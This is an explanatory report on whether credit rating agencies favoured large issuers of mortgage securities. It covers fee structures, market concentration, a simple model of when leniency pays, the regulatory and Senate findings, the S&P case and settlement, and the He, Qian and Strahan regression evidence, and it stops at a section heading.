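# Issuer size and client concentration as sources of pressure on credit rating agencies

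## How rating agencies are paid and what makes a client large

A credit rating agency is a company that publishes opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. The opinions are grades that run from AAA for the safest debt down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to the grades for debt in or near default. Investors use the grades to decide what to buy and how much interest to ask for. Regulators also use the grades in their rules, so a bank or insurer needs less capital in reserve if the securities it holds have high ratings.

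In most cases, the issuer of the debt pays the agency to rate it. Critics have long called this a conflict of interest, and the collapse of the American mortgage market in 2007 led economists to ask more specifically whether agencies treated their largest clients more leniently than their small ones. An agency that did so would be granting a rating favor, meaning a better rating than a less important client would have received for the same risk. The question has since become relevant to organizations that test AI models, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and could hire these testers.

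### Who pays, and when the fee is lost

Until the late 1960s, investors paid for ratings by subscription, and only subscribers saw them. The agencies then moved to the issuer-pays model, in which the issuer pays the agency and the agency publishes the rating for free. In the mortgage market, the issuer is the bank or finance company that creates and sells a security. Almost the whole industry now works this way, according to *Credit Ratings* (2024), a study of how ratings affect the way companies finance themselves. Agencies still earn some money from investors. Moody's took in $258.7 million from research in 2006, but fees from issuers made up most of the revenue of its ratings business, according to its *Form 10-K* (2007).

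S&P's published fee for rating corporate bonds in 2008 was up to 4.25 basis points for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011), the working-paper version of the central study of large mortgage issuers, cites these figures. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company that sold $500 million of bonds would pay at most $212,500. S&P also said it would consider other arrangements for issuers with a large volume of business.

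An agency rating mortgage securities could do much of the work and earn nothing. An investment bank would show a planned deal to several agencies, hear their views, discuss changes to the structure, and only then choose which to hire. Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, investigated the practice and found that the agencies charged nothing for the initial review or discussions and typically collected a fee only if the bank selected them for the final rating. His June 2008 announcement, *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (Mondo Visione, 2008), called this "free previews" for the banks. An agency with a stricter view than its competitors therefore risked the entire fee. Investors had no reliable way to find out that a bank had passed over a stricter agency, since issuers did not have to disclose which agencies they had consulted.

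The three agencies agreed with Cuomo to charge for their work whether or not the bank selected them, and to disclose the deals that banks had submitted for initial review. CBS News, in *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies*, described the new fees as partial upfront payments, so some of the money still depended on selection. The agreement covered only securities backed by non-prime mortgages and ran for 42 months, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*. By 2008 hardly any of that market was left. During the boom, an issuer that dropped an agency before publication usually paid it little or nothing.

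### A mortgage deal of $100 million

An issuer creates a mortgage security by pooling home loans and selling investors the right to the payments that homeowners will make on them, a process called securitization. The issuer divides the deal into tranches, each with its own rating and its own place in the order in which tranches take losses.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical $100 million deal, split into an $80 million AAA tranche, a $10 million BBB tranche and a $10 million B tranche. If homeowners default and the pool loses money, the B tranche absorbs the first $10 million of losses and the BBB tranche absorbs the next $10 million. The AAA tranche therefore has a $20 million cushion, and its holders lose money only if losses exceed that amount.

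The AAA share is the fraction of a deal's value that the issuer sells with the highest rating, here 80 percent. Suppose the agency instead lets $85 million of the same deal carry the AAA rating, and the B tranche shrinks to $5 million. The mortgages and the losses on them are the same, but different people bear those losses.

| Loss on the pool | With $80m AAA, $10m BBB, $10m B | With $85m AAA, $10m BBB, $5m B |
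|---|---|---|
| $4 million | B loses $4m | B loses $4m |
| $8 million | B loses $8m | B loses $5m, BBB loses $3m |
| $18 million | B loses $10m, BBB loses $8m | B loses $5m, BBB loses $10m, AAA loses $3m |

The AAA cushion has fallen from $20 million to $15 million, and the BBB cushion has halved. Every tranche is now riskier, but the ratings have not changed.

The issuer gains because buyers of AAA debt accept less interest. As a rough example, suppose investors want half a percentage point above a benchmark rate on the AAA tranche, 2 points on the BBB tranche and 5 points on the B tranche. This extra interest is $1.1 million a year on the original deal and $875,000 with $85 million at AAA. The deal costs $225,000 a year less to finance, which means the issuer can sell the same pool of mortgages for more money.

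This only works if there are enough buyers for AAA debt, and in those years there were. Pension funds with limits on risk wanted it for its return, banks and insurers wanted it because they had to hold little capital against it, and it served as collateral for short-term borrowing. He, Qian and Strahan (2010) explain in a companion paper, *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, that given this demand, a larger AAA share raised the total revenue from a deal.

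Real deals had more tranches than this one, about 15 on average, and a higher AAA share. Across 5,548 deals from 2000 to 2006, He and colleagues found a mean AAA share of 89 percent and a median of 94 percent. Only about 1 percent of corporate bonds were rated AAA. A pool of safe mortgages needs less of a cushion than a pool of risky ones, so a high AAA share does not show that an agency was lenient. To tell whether an agency favored an issuer, a researcher has to know how good the mortgages were, and the agencies saw more of that information than outsiders do.

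### What the yield spread adds

The calculation above also assumed that investors did not notice the thinner cushion. If they do, they will ask for more interest, which raises the yield spread. The yield spread is the interest a security pays above a benchmark rate, measured in basis points.

For floating-rate tranches, He and colleagues define the spread as the fixed markup over a reference rate, such as the one-month interbank lending rate. For fixed- or variable-rate tranches, they subtract the yield on a US Treasury security of similar life from the tranche's initial interest rate. The average spread at issue was 147 basis points, so an investor with $10 million in a tranche with that spread would earn $147,000 a year more than the benchmark paid.

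Researchers can use spreads to check a rating. If the rating captured all the risk, two otherwise similar AAA tranches should pay about the same. Where one pays clearly more, its buyers probably thought it was riskier, even though the agency rated both AAA. He and colleagues use this comparison, along with the AAA share and later price falls, to look for signs that agencies favored large issuers.

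### A market with few sellers

Large issuers mattered because there were so few of them. The table shows the biggest issuers' share of new American mortgage securities each year, by number of deals. The top-ten figures are from the 2011 paper and the top-five figures are from its 2010 companion. Both exclude securities sold by the government-sponsored companies, such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

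| Year | Largest issuer | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | General Motors | 38% | 55% |
| 2001 | General Motors | 47% | 68% |
| 2002 | General Motors | 45% | 67% |
| 2003 | General Motors | 42% | 64% |
| 2004 | Countrywide | 40% | 60% |
| 2005 | Countrywide | 41% | 59% |
| 2006 | Countrywide | 39% | 59% |

General Motors is on the list because its finance arm, GMAC, was a major mortgage lender. General Motors, the mortgage lender Countrywide and the investment bank Lehman Brothers were among the ten largest issuers in all seven years. An agency that had a dispute with one of them could expect to deal with it again the following year.

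Concentration was highest in 2001 and had eased by the boom years of 2004 to 2006, but the amount of money involved grew during the boom. Lenders made about $65 billion of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) a year in the late 1990s and more than $600 billion in 2006, and the agencies' income grew with the business. Structured finance, which includes mortgage securities, brought in $886.7 million of Moody's $2,037.1 million revenue in 2006, or 44 percent. Corporate bonds brought in 32 percent, according to He and colleagues, but that figure seems to combine corporate finance (19 percent) with the ratings of financial institutions and governments (13 percent), based on the revenue chart in Moody's *Annual Report 2006*.

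The 44 percent covers a whole line of business, including securities backed by commercial property, credit cards and corporate loans as well as home mortgages. It does not mean that any one bank accounted for a large part of Moody's income. Moody's told shareholders that it did not depend so heavily on one or a few customers that losing one would materially harm its business. The agencies' standard defence was that they had thousands of clients, so no single piece of work brought in enough money to create a conflict. The magazine Euromoney called that defence "increasingly specious" because structured finance was driving the growth.

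The defence is much stronger for corporate bonds. Moody's had ratings relationships with more than 12,000 corporate issuers at the end of 2006. A typical company sells bonds only occasionally and has few other deals to offer or withhold. Its bonds also depend on the fortunes of one business, which an investor can study without an agency's help. A mortgage issuer might bring dozens of deals a year, each backed by thousands of loans, and many buyers had little to go on except the rating.

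### Three ways to measure the size of a client

"Large client" can mean several things, and the studies and rules on the subject do not all use the same measure.

Issuer market share is an issuer's share of all deals sold in a year, whichever agency rated them. Research by He and colleagues uses this measure from the year before the deal. In their charts, a "big" issuer is one in the top tenth of issuers by market share that year, not necessarily one with 10 percent of the market.

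Client revenue share is the fraction of one agency's revenue that comes from one client. The American legal limit on dependence uses this measure.

Shared business is the value of an issuer's securities that one agency rates over twelve months. An issuer has a separate figure for each agency it uses. The finance economists Matthias Efing and Harald Hau based their study on the business between each issuer and each agency.

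An invented case shows how far apart the three can be. Northfield, a mortgage issuer, sells 50 of the 500 deals that reach the market in a year. Each deal is worth $400 million. Agency A, with total revenue of $2 billion, rates 40 of them. Agency B, a small firm with revenue of $20 million, rates the other ten. Both charge 4 basis points. (Most real tranches had two ratings or more. Here each deal has one, to keep the sums short.)

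| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield's issuer market share | 10% | 10% |
| Shared business with Northfield | $16 billion | $4 billion |
| Fees from Northfield | $6.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Client revenue share | 0.32% | 8% |

Northfield is four times as large a client for A as for B when measured by shared business, but 25 times as large for B as for A when measured by client revenue share. Its market share is the same for both, so market share cannot explain why one might treat Northfield more gently than the other.

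Client revenue share is the closest measure of what an agency would lose if the client left, but outsiders can rarely calculate it because agencies do not normally publish their fees for each client. Researchers can calculate the other two measures from records of who sold which securities and who rated them, but both can miss much of that loss. If Northfield moves its ten remaining deals from agency B to agency A, its market share stays at 10 percent and A's revenue rises by less than a tenth of one percent, but B loses 8 percent of its income.

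## How a large client can put pressure on a rating agency

A large client can put pressure on a rating agency without openly threatening it, because a client that is refused the rating it wants may take the current deal and later ones to a competitor. An agency that gives in keeps the fees but risks its reputation with investors. Whether the agency gains by giving in depends on how much business the client brings and how likely anyone is to find out.

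### A simple inequality

A rough inequality shows how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Leniency pays when

s × q > p × L

Here s is the client's share of the agency's revenue, and q is the added chance that the client leaves if the agency refuses to be lenient. The chance that someone exposes the leniency is p, and L is the share of its total revenue that the agency would then lose.

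Suppose an agency has a 50 percent chance of losing a client if it refuses a lenient rating, and a 2 percent chance of being exposed if it grants one, which would cost it half its revenue. Leniency then pays for any client that brings in more than 2 percent of revenue. At an agency with revenue of $2 billion, a client at exactly 2 percent brings in $40 million, so refusing costs $20 million on average. Leniency also costs $20 million on average, because it carries a 2 percent chance of losing $1 billion. With a larger client, refusing costs more, but the risk of exposure stays the same.

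Northfield, the hypothetical mortgage issuer described earlier, provided 0.32 percent of agency A's revenue and 8 percent of agency B's. With these revenue shares, B would give in to pressure from Northfield and A would refuse.

The threshold varies greatly with p and L. The table shows the revenue share above which leniency is profitable, with q fixed at 50 percent.

| Chance of exposure (p) | Agency would lose 50% of revenue | Agency would lose 25% | Agency would lose 10% |
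|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

When failures are rare, p is low, because investors can catch a lenient rating only if the mortgages do badly, and even then they may blame bad luck or the wider economy. Suppose a leniently rated AAA tranche has a 1 percent chance of losing money, and investors would trace the loss to leniency one time in five. Then p is 0.2 percent. If exposure would still cost half of all revenue, leniency pays for any client above 0.2 percent, and agency A would favor Northfield too.

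A housing boom lowers p further. While prices rise, homeowners who cannot make their payments can usually sell the house or refinance the loan, so even weak mortgages cause few losses. In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) draw on earlier theory to predict that agencies would favor important clients most in the boom years 2004 to 2006, when defaults seemed unlikely and fee income was high.

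L can also be small. If all the large agencies have made the same mistake, issuers gain little by switching between them. Many buyers also need a rating whether or not they believe it. Efing and Hau cite a count from June 2008, when at least 44 rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, used ratings in some way.

Competition between agencies can also lower the threshold. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, builds a formal model of a similar trade-off, in which an agency weighs the current fee against the future value of a good reputation. In this model, competition makes ratings worse because it reduces the value of a good reputation without changing what the agency gains from a dishonest rating.

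Among other simplifications, the inequality considers each client separately, which can be misleading. Suppose ten clients each provide 1 percent of revenue, below the 2 percent threshold. If a single housing crash would expose every favor at once, the agency runs the same 2 percent risk of losing half its revenue whether it favors one client or all ten. Favoring all ten saves 5 percent of revenue on average, against an expected loss of 1 percent. An agency could therefore be lenient to almost every issuer in a market where it has no large clients.

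The inequality also leaves out time. A client can leave this month, but a bad mortgage rating may take years to come to light, and a manager with an annual bonus may care little about losses that fall on a successor. The size of the favor also matters, since investors are less likely to notice a small increase in the AAA share than a large one. q depends on the competition, because a client that gets the same strict answer from every agency has no reason to leave. Some analysts would also refuse on principle, regardless of the money involved.

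### Frenkel's model of double reputation

The inequality describes an agency responding to a client that might leave. Sivan Frenkel argues in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) that an agency may also inflate ratings to build a reputation among issuers for being lenient.

An agency wants investors to consider it credible, because nobody would pay for its ratings otherwise. It also wants issuers to consider it lenient, because they choose whom to hire. Frenkel calls this combination a "double reputation". The model builds on research into "cheap talk", economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and that listeners cannot immediately check. Earlier models of reputation in cheap talk had one audience, but Frenkel adds a second, so the same rating affects the agency's reputation with both investors and issuers.

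A simplified version, which is a sketch of the reasoning and not Frenkel's own formal model, has one agency, several issuers and many investors. Events happen in this order:

1. An issuer brings the agency a pool of weak mortgages. The issuer and the agency know that they are weak, but investors do not.
2. The agency publishes either an honest rating or an inflated one.
3. Investors see the rating and decide what to pay for the securities, depending on how far they trust the agency.
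4. The issuer compares the rating with what it knows about the mortgages. If weak mortgages got a high rating, the issuer learns that the agency is lenient.
5. The issuer chooses an agency for its next deal. It prefers a lenient one, as long as investors still trust it.
6. Over the following years the mortgages do well or badly. If they do badly, investors trust the agency less, but they cannot be sure that it was lenient, because honest ratings sometimes fail too.

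An inflated rating therefore improves the agency's private reputation with the issuer at once, but damages its public reputation with investors only later, and only if the mortgages fail. The issuer needs the agency to have both reputations, because a high rating from an agency that nobody trusts would not persuade investors to accept a lower interest rate.

The number of issuers matters because an agency that favors one issuer can expect extra business only from that issuer. Other issuers see the high rating but do not know how weak the mortgages were.

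Suppose issuers will sell 100 deals next year, divided equally among them, and the agency earns the same fee for each deal it rates. An issuer normally hires the agency for 50 percent of its deals, but for 80 percent if it knows the agency is lenient. Inflating one rating carries a 5 percent chance of losing 40 fees, so it costs the agency 2 fees on average.

| Number of issuers | Deals per issuer | Average gain from one inflated rating | Average cost |
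|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 6 fees | 2 fees |
| 10 | 10 | 3 fees | 2 fees |
| 15 | 6.7 | 2 fees | 2 fees |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 fees | 2 fees |

With these numbers, inflating ratings is profitable for the agency if there are fewer than 15 issuers. With thousands of issuers that seldom return, as in the corporate bond market, the agency would take the same risk for almost no gain. Frenkel suggests that the small number of issuers explains why ratings were inflated specifically in mortgage securities.

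This reasoning depends on issuers knowing more than investors and on issuers choosing the agency. If investors had data on every loan and the time to study it, they would notice a lenient rating as soon as the issuer did, so the agency could not favor the issuer and still seem strict to investors. If a regulator assigned agencies to deals, a reputation for leniency among issuers would bring in no business. The argument would also be weaker if deals failed quickly and obviously, because the agency would lose investors' trust before it had earned much from the issuer's trust.

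The sketch also assumes that issuers keep what they learn to themselves. If bankers instead tell each other which agency is easy to deal with, one favor can attract many clients, and inflating ratings can be profitable even in a market without large issuers.

Investors might also expect inflated ratings in markets with few issuers, and pay less for highly rated securities there. An issuer would then gain less from an inflated rating, but it would still gain something, because some buyers need the rating only to satisfy a rule.

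The model shows how a small number of issuers could lead to inflated ratings, but not that it did. Mortgage securities were also much more complex than corporate bonds, and theory that Efing and Hau cite predicts inflated ratings for complex securities even without repeat clients, because accurate information costs the agency more and outsiders have more trouble detecting the inflation. The housing boom is another possible cause. To separate these explanations, researchers need evidence on how agencies treated particular clients.

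### The SEC's count of arrangers

In July 2008 the SEC's staff published the results of an examination of the three largest agencies. Part of it concerned arrangers, the banks that put deals together and sell them to investors. An arranger may be the issuer or work for other issuers.

The staff reviewed a sample of 642 subprime mortgage deals, according to the magazine CFO. Twelve of the 22 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the deals by both number and dollar value, an average of about 43 deals each. The staff also reviewed 368 collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which are securities backed by other debt, in this case tranches of mortgage securities. Eleven of the 26 CDO arrangers handled most of the business.

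Arrangers had substantial influence over which agencies rated a deal, so an agency that upset one arranger might lose deals from several issuers. Figures on issuers alone would understate this risk. Arrangers could also adjust a deal's structure to get the rating they wanted, which is harder to do with ordinary corporate debt.

These counts show that a few banks were in a position to apply pressure, but not that any bank got a better rating as a result. In the SEC's announcement, Lori Richards, who directed its examinations office, said that the staff had found shortcomings in the rating processes of every firm it examined and that the firms had agreed to broad reforms. The SEC (2009) tightened its rules the following February, partly in response to practices the staff had identified. The new rules banned certain practices that create conflicts of interest and required agencies to publish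 more about their methods and the performance of their ratings.

### What the Senate investigation found

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in April 2011, after a two-year bipartisan inquiry. The report attributed inaccurate credit ratings to several causes, including the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks to inflate ratings, inaccurate models, and too few resources for rating deals and monitoring them afterwards.

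The subcommittee also considered the way issuers paid for ratings a significant cause, because the agencies depended on the Wall Street firms that profited from the products the agencies rated. These findings carry more weight than a plaintiff's allegations because they come from a congressional committee that had read the agencies' internal documents, but they are not a court's judgment.

Several of these causes would have affected clients of every size. A model that underestimates mortgage losses, for example, inflates ratings for small issuers as well as large ones. The subcommittee also found that legal requirements for banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets created pressure to inflate ratings. An agency could face that pressure without depending on any particular client.

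The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, reported that internal emails and other documents described the agencies as "beholden" to investment banks. In an S&P email from May 2004, which the subcommittee published as an exhibit, the writer reported that S&P had just lost a "huge" mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's. The writer treated this as more serious than the usual loss of a deal over rating criteria, the general rules and models an agency applies, including how large a cushion an AAA tranche needs.

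The Mizuho email names a client and connects lost business with the strictness of S&P's criteria, which shows that staff knew strict criteria could reduce revenue. On its own, it does not show that S&P then gave Mizuho a better rating. Another exhibit charts the agencies' biggest clients but does not show how the agencies treated them.

### The Justice Department's allegations

On February 4, 2013, the Justice Department sued S&P and its parent company, McGraw-Hill, in a federal court in California, accusing S&P of misrepresenting the risk of mortgage securities and CDOs. The $5 billion case rested on a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for certain kinds of criminal fraud, according to JURIST's *Federal judge denies credit rating agency’s motion to dismiss fraud lawsuit* (2013).

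Part of the complaint concerned "Client Value Managers", S&P employees who managed commercial relationships with clients. The department quoted a July 2004 internal S&P memorandum about setting criteria in structured finance. In the passage as Efing and Hau reproduce it, the memorandum gave these managers a role in "criteria discussion". Staff were supposed to consult them for client information and feedback, and to include their views when seeking a "market perspective".

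An agency can have good reasons to ask clients about a new model, since clients may spot mistakes in it and need to know how it will affect deals they are preparing. But clients are much more likely to complain about a model that is too strict than one that is too lenient, and a manager responsible for keeping their business has a strong incentive to pass those complaints on. If the agency hears mostly from people who want lower standards, its criteria may loosen even if nobody asks for a particular rating.

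In a February 2013 speech about the lawsuit, a Department of Justice official also said that S&P knew by March 2007 that huge downgrades of mortgage securities were inevitable. These downgrades would have reduced the value of bonds held by some of S&P's "most significant bank clients". According to the department, the banks packaged the bonds into CDOs and sold them to investors before they could lose value, and S&P knowingly helped.

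Newspapers paid more attention to the colorful messages in the case. Insurance Journal (2013) quoted a CDO analyst who wrote in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". This suggests that some analysts had a low opinion of S&P's standards, but the message was not specifically about large clients. The same article quoted a newer analyst who told a client in July 2007 that there had been a lot of pressure within S&P to downgrade deals earlier, which indicates that some staff wanted stricter ratings than S&P was publishing.

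### S&P's answer

Standard & Poor's (2013) responded that the lawsuit had no legal merit. It argued that the government was blaming it for failing to predict the full extent of the housing crash, which almost nobody had predicted. S&P said the government was ignoring its downgrades of mortgage securities, its public warnings before the crisis, and its decision to require more collateral for AAA ratings on CDOs. It also said it had invested $400 million since 2007 to strengthen its ratings.

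The widespread failure to foresee the crash is a reasonable defence against the charge that S&P's forecasts were poor, but not against the charge that it let commercial interests influence its models. Moody's and Fitch made similar mistakes, but they also faced the incentives of the issuer-pays model, so the similarity does not show whether those incentives were to blame.

In July 2013 the judge refused S&P's request to dismiss the case, JURIST reported. At that stage, an American court generally considers whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it had occurred, so the ruling did not establish that the allegations were true.

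S&P had also claimed that the government sued it in retaliation for downgrading the United States' credit rating in 2011. S&P withdrew that claim when it settled in 2015, and acknowledged that the evidence it had received from the government did not support the claim.

### What S&P acknowledged in 2015

S&P and its parent paid $1.375 billion to settle, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia, which had brought their own cases. S&P also acknowledged a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. That acknowledgment makes the statement much stronger evidence of commercial influence than the complaint alone.

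Under S&P's published code, analysts were not supposed to consider its fees or business relationships when deciding on a rating. In 2004, however, business considerations influenced S&P's work on a new version of CDO Evaluator, one of its models for rating CDOs. The head of the Global CDO group wanted the update to have little effect on riskier deals, to protect that part of the business. He wanted ratings of safer deals to rise by two or three notches (steps on the rating scale) so that S&P could gain market share.

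A senior analyst proposed changes to the model, and the head of the group resisted them because he thought they would significantly reduce S&P's market share and business. He said another manager did the same. The group head also told staff to begin testing his own table of default assumptions with customers, partly, he said, for business reasons. S&P did not adopt the table.

S&P planned to release the new version after July 11, 2005, and sent information about it to several investment banks. On July 18 and 19, a Client Value Manager summarized one bank's response for colleagues. According to the summary, S&P's ratings under the existing version were better than those of Moody's and Fitch for CDOs backed by certain lower-rated assets. S&P would lose this advantage under the new version without making up for it on high-quality assets, where Moody's and Fitch could already offer better ratings.

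On July 20, the new head of the group reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release while it looked for ways to deal with such results. She mentioned the bank's comment that S&P would miss potential business. The bank had compared the agencies by how favorable their ratings were. This is the clearest documented case of a client's reaction affecting S&P's criteria.

In November 2006 the head of the S&P group that monitored already-rated mortgage securities sent two executives a spreadsheet titled "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already amounted to at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest-rated tranche.

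On February 7, 2007, her staff recommended a public warning about tranches from around 30 deals and closer internal review of tranches from another 20. Under the meeting's agenda, later rating actions could be taken only after a discussion of how they would affect the structured finance business. Five days later, a committee that included staff who rated new deals issued public warnings about 18 tranches from 11 deals.

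Accounts of that decision differ. The head of the monitoring group wrote immediately afterwards that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives, worried about losing business, would not let her downgrade as she wanted. S&P did not announce large-scale action until July 10, when it placed 612 classes of subprime securities under review for possible downgrade. Until then, it kept rating CDOs backed by such securities without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected.

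The two sides described the settlement differently. In *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, one official said S&P had allowed "the pursuit of profits to bias its ratings", and another said S&P had admitted facts showing its "unlawful role" in the crisis. S&P's parent stressed that the settlement contained no findings that it had broken the law (Fortune, 2015). The agreement records that there was no trial or final ruling on the merits. S&P admitted that commercial concerns had affected decisions about its model, but did not admit to fraud or to giving its largest clients better ratings than other clients.

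### Large clients or market share in general

Most of this evidence concerns S&P's wish for more business from the market as a whole. Only some of it involves a particular client.

| Evidence | Client | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arrangers in the SEC's sample | 12 arrangers as a group | Finding by the SEC's staff |
| Email about a lost deal, May 2004 | Mizuho, by name | Internal S&P email published by the Senate |
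| Client Value Managers' role in setting criteria, July 2004 | Clients in general | Allegation in the complaint, quoting an S&P memorandum |
| Business goals for CDO Evaluator, 2004 | None; market share in general | S&P acknowledged it |
| Slower release of CDO Evaluator, July 2005 | One investment bank, unnamed | S&P acknowledged it |
| Help for banks selling mortgage bonds through CDOs, 2007 | "Most significant bank clients", unnamed | Allegation |
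| Limited warnings about mortgage securities, February 2007 | None; effect on the business in general | S&P acknowledged the events and its colleagues' accounts of the motive |

Mizuho is the only client named in the table, and losing one huge deal from it does not make it one of S&P's largest clients. The unnamed investment bank of 2005 may have been a major client, but the statement of facts does not give its size. The allegation about S&P's most significant bank clients is the most relevant to client size, but S&P did not acknowledge it.

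The delayed model also shows why rating favors can be hard to measure. One bank's comments contributed to the delay, but S&P used the same model for other issuers' CDOs. If a large client persuades an agency to keep lenient criteria, small clients benefit too. A comparison between large and small clients would miss this shared benefit because it can detect only the extra leniency that large clients receive on their own deals.

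## Large issuers of American mortgage securities, 2000–2006

S&P's documents show that commercial concerns influenced its models, but not whether its largest clients got better ratings than its smaller ones. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan investigated this question by comparing market data on the mortgage securities that large and small issuers sold between 2000 and 2006.

He and colleagues reasoned that if agencies favored large issuers, those issuers would sell a larger share of each deal as AAA. Investors who suspected this would demand more interest on large issuers' securities than on small issuers' securities with the same rating. Large issuers' securities would also lose more value once the housing market declined. The data fit all three predictions, mainly in the boom years, but several of the results for AAA tranches weaken or disappear in a stricter comparison that follows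 each issuer over time.

The estimates below come from the July 2011 working paper by He and colleagues. Some numbers may differ in the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012.

### Deals, tranches and prices

He and colleagues took their list of deals from a commercial database and collected ratings, interest rates and prices by hand from Bloomberg. Many deals had incomplete records, so the number of observations varies from test to test.

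| Outcome | Observations available | Observations in the main regressions |
|---|---|---|
| AAA share | 5,548 deals | 5,429 deals |
| Yield spread at issue | 65,895 tranches | 25,129 AAA and 19,179 lower-rated tranches |
| Price change to April 2009 | 9,299 tranches | 3,602 AAA and 2,624 lower-rated tranches |

Bloomberg had price histories only for the larger deals. About 45 percent of the tranches with a price history had paid off before the crisis, so the median tranche lost only 0.8 percent of its price, although the average loss was about 15 percent.

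The measure of size is the issuer's market share in the previous year, by number of deals, so a generous rating this year cannot have raised it. Shares by dollar value gave very similar results. The average tranche came from an issuer with 5 percent of the market. To illustrate their results, He and colleagues compare a very small issuer with one that has 10 percent, such as Countrywide or General Motors.

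The variable HOT measures the boom as the fraction of the sample's securities, by dollar value, that issuers sold in a given year. It was 5 percent in 2000 and 25 percent in 2006. Because HOT has only one value per year, it cannot separate the effect of business volume from that of anything else that changed as the market grew, such as looser lending standards.

### The three equations

In simplified form, He and colleagues estimated these equations:

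AAA share = a × size + b × size × HOT + other characteristics

log of yield spread = c × size + d × size × HOT + rating + other characteristics

price change = e × size + f × size × HOT + rating + other characteristics

Size is market share expressed as a fraction, so 10 percent is 0.1. The letters are coefficients, numbers that a regression estimates from the data. If b is positive, for example, the link between size and AAA share was stronger in years when the market was busier. Every equation also adjusts for the year, so it compares securities from the same year.

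An agency rates a deal before investors buy it, and the security's price later rises or falls. Fuller versions of the yield equation therefore include the AAA share as a possible influence, and fuller versions of the price equation include both the AAA share and the yield. For tranches below AAA, He and colleagues use the fraction of the deal with the same rating or a better one. In their $100 million example, this fraction is 90 percent for the BBB tranche and 100 percent for the B tranche. They call it the "level of subordination", which is confusing because a higher number means less protection.

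They ran each equation with and without issuer fixed effects. Without fixed effects, the equation compares Countrywide with small lenders, so any lasting difference, such as the kind of mortgages they specialized in, could look like an effect of size. With fixed effects, it compares Countrywide across years when its market share was higher or lower.

Issuer fixed effects remove lasting differences between issuers, but they also remove much useful information, because issuers such as Countrywide, General Motors and Lehman Brothers were large throughout the period. Jie He and colleagues think this version probably controls for too much. A result that disappears with fixed effects may still reflect issuer size, but it could equally reflect some other permanent feature of large issuers.

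### A slightly larger AAA share

In 2000 the median AAA share was just above 96 percent for both large and small issuers. It then fell for both groups, but less for large issuers, and by 2006 the gap was about 10 percentage points. He and colleagues relied on this widening gap in their 2010 companion paper. The averages for the two periods show a smaller change.

| AAA share | Small issuers | Large issuers | Gap |
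|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 2000–2003 | 90.3% | 92.1% | 1.9 points |
| Mean, 2004–2006 | 85.7% | 88.1% | 2.5 points |
| Median, 2000–2003 | 94.2% | 96.5% | 2.3 points |
| Median, 2004–2006 | 88.4% | 93.9% | 5.5 points |

After controlling for other characteristics, He and colleagues estimate that the share of a deal rated AAA was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher for an issuer with 10 percent of the market than for a very small issuer. On a $400 million deal, that is an extra $6 million to $8 million rated AAA. The regressions show little sign that the difference grew during the boom. The coefficient on the interaction between issuer size and the boom period (size × HOT) is only marginally significant, and only when the equation leaves out the issuer's own credit rating. With issuer fixed effects, the estimated effect of size is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

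The test controls for the location of the mortgages and how long investors would wait for repayment, but not for whether the loans were subprime or how good the borrowers' credit was. This is a serious problem because subprime pools need thicker cushions than pools of safer loans, so large issuers would have had higher AAA shares if small issuers had simply moved further into subprime. The companion paper calls this explanation inconsistent with the failure of all five of the largest issuers of 2006. That reply is weak because a company's failure does not show what mortgages its smaller rivals were selling, and General Motors got into trouble mostly because of its car business.

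He and colleagues expect the missing information to bias the result the other way. If large issuers could get good ratings for bad mortgages, they would put worse mortgages into their deals. An honest agency would then have given those deals a smaller AAA share, so giving them the same share as smaller issuers' deals would still be favorable treatment. Both arguments are plausible, and without better data on the mortgages there is no way to tell which bias is larger. He and colleagues describe the test as "suggestive rather than definitive".

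### Why a higher yield at the same rating is evidence

The yield test relies on investors' judgment, so it needs less information about the mortgages. If investors demand a higher yield on Countrywide's AAA tranche than on a similar AAA tranche from a small lender, they may suspect that the agency rated Countrywide's too generously.

Worse mortgages are less of a problem for this test than for the AAA-share test. A rating is supposed to account for mortgage quality, so a pool of worse mortgages should have a thicker cushion, and its AAA tranche should be about as safe as any other. If investors still demand more interest, they think the agency did not require a thick enough cushion.

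The test can miss favors the agencies granted or indicate favors that did not exist. If investors trusted the agencies completely, they would have charged every AAA issuer the same even if the agencies had granted favors, which would then show up only when prices fell later. Investors might also have charged large issuers more for reasons unrelated to the agencies.

Buyers also may not have known about a favor. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2026), a study of corporate loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's rating, suggests that investors' awareness depends on how close they are to the borrower. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a company if the downgrade would raise its borrowing costs, and they were more lenient with their most profitable clients. The banks that made the loans priced in this conflict of interest, but investors who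 bought the loans later did so less fully.

### Yields in the boom and before it

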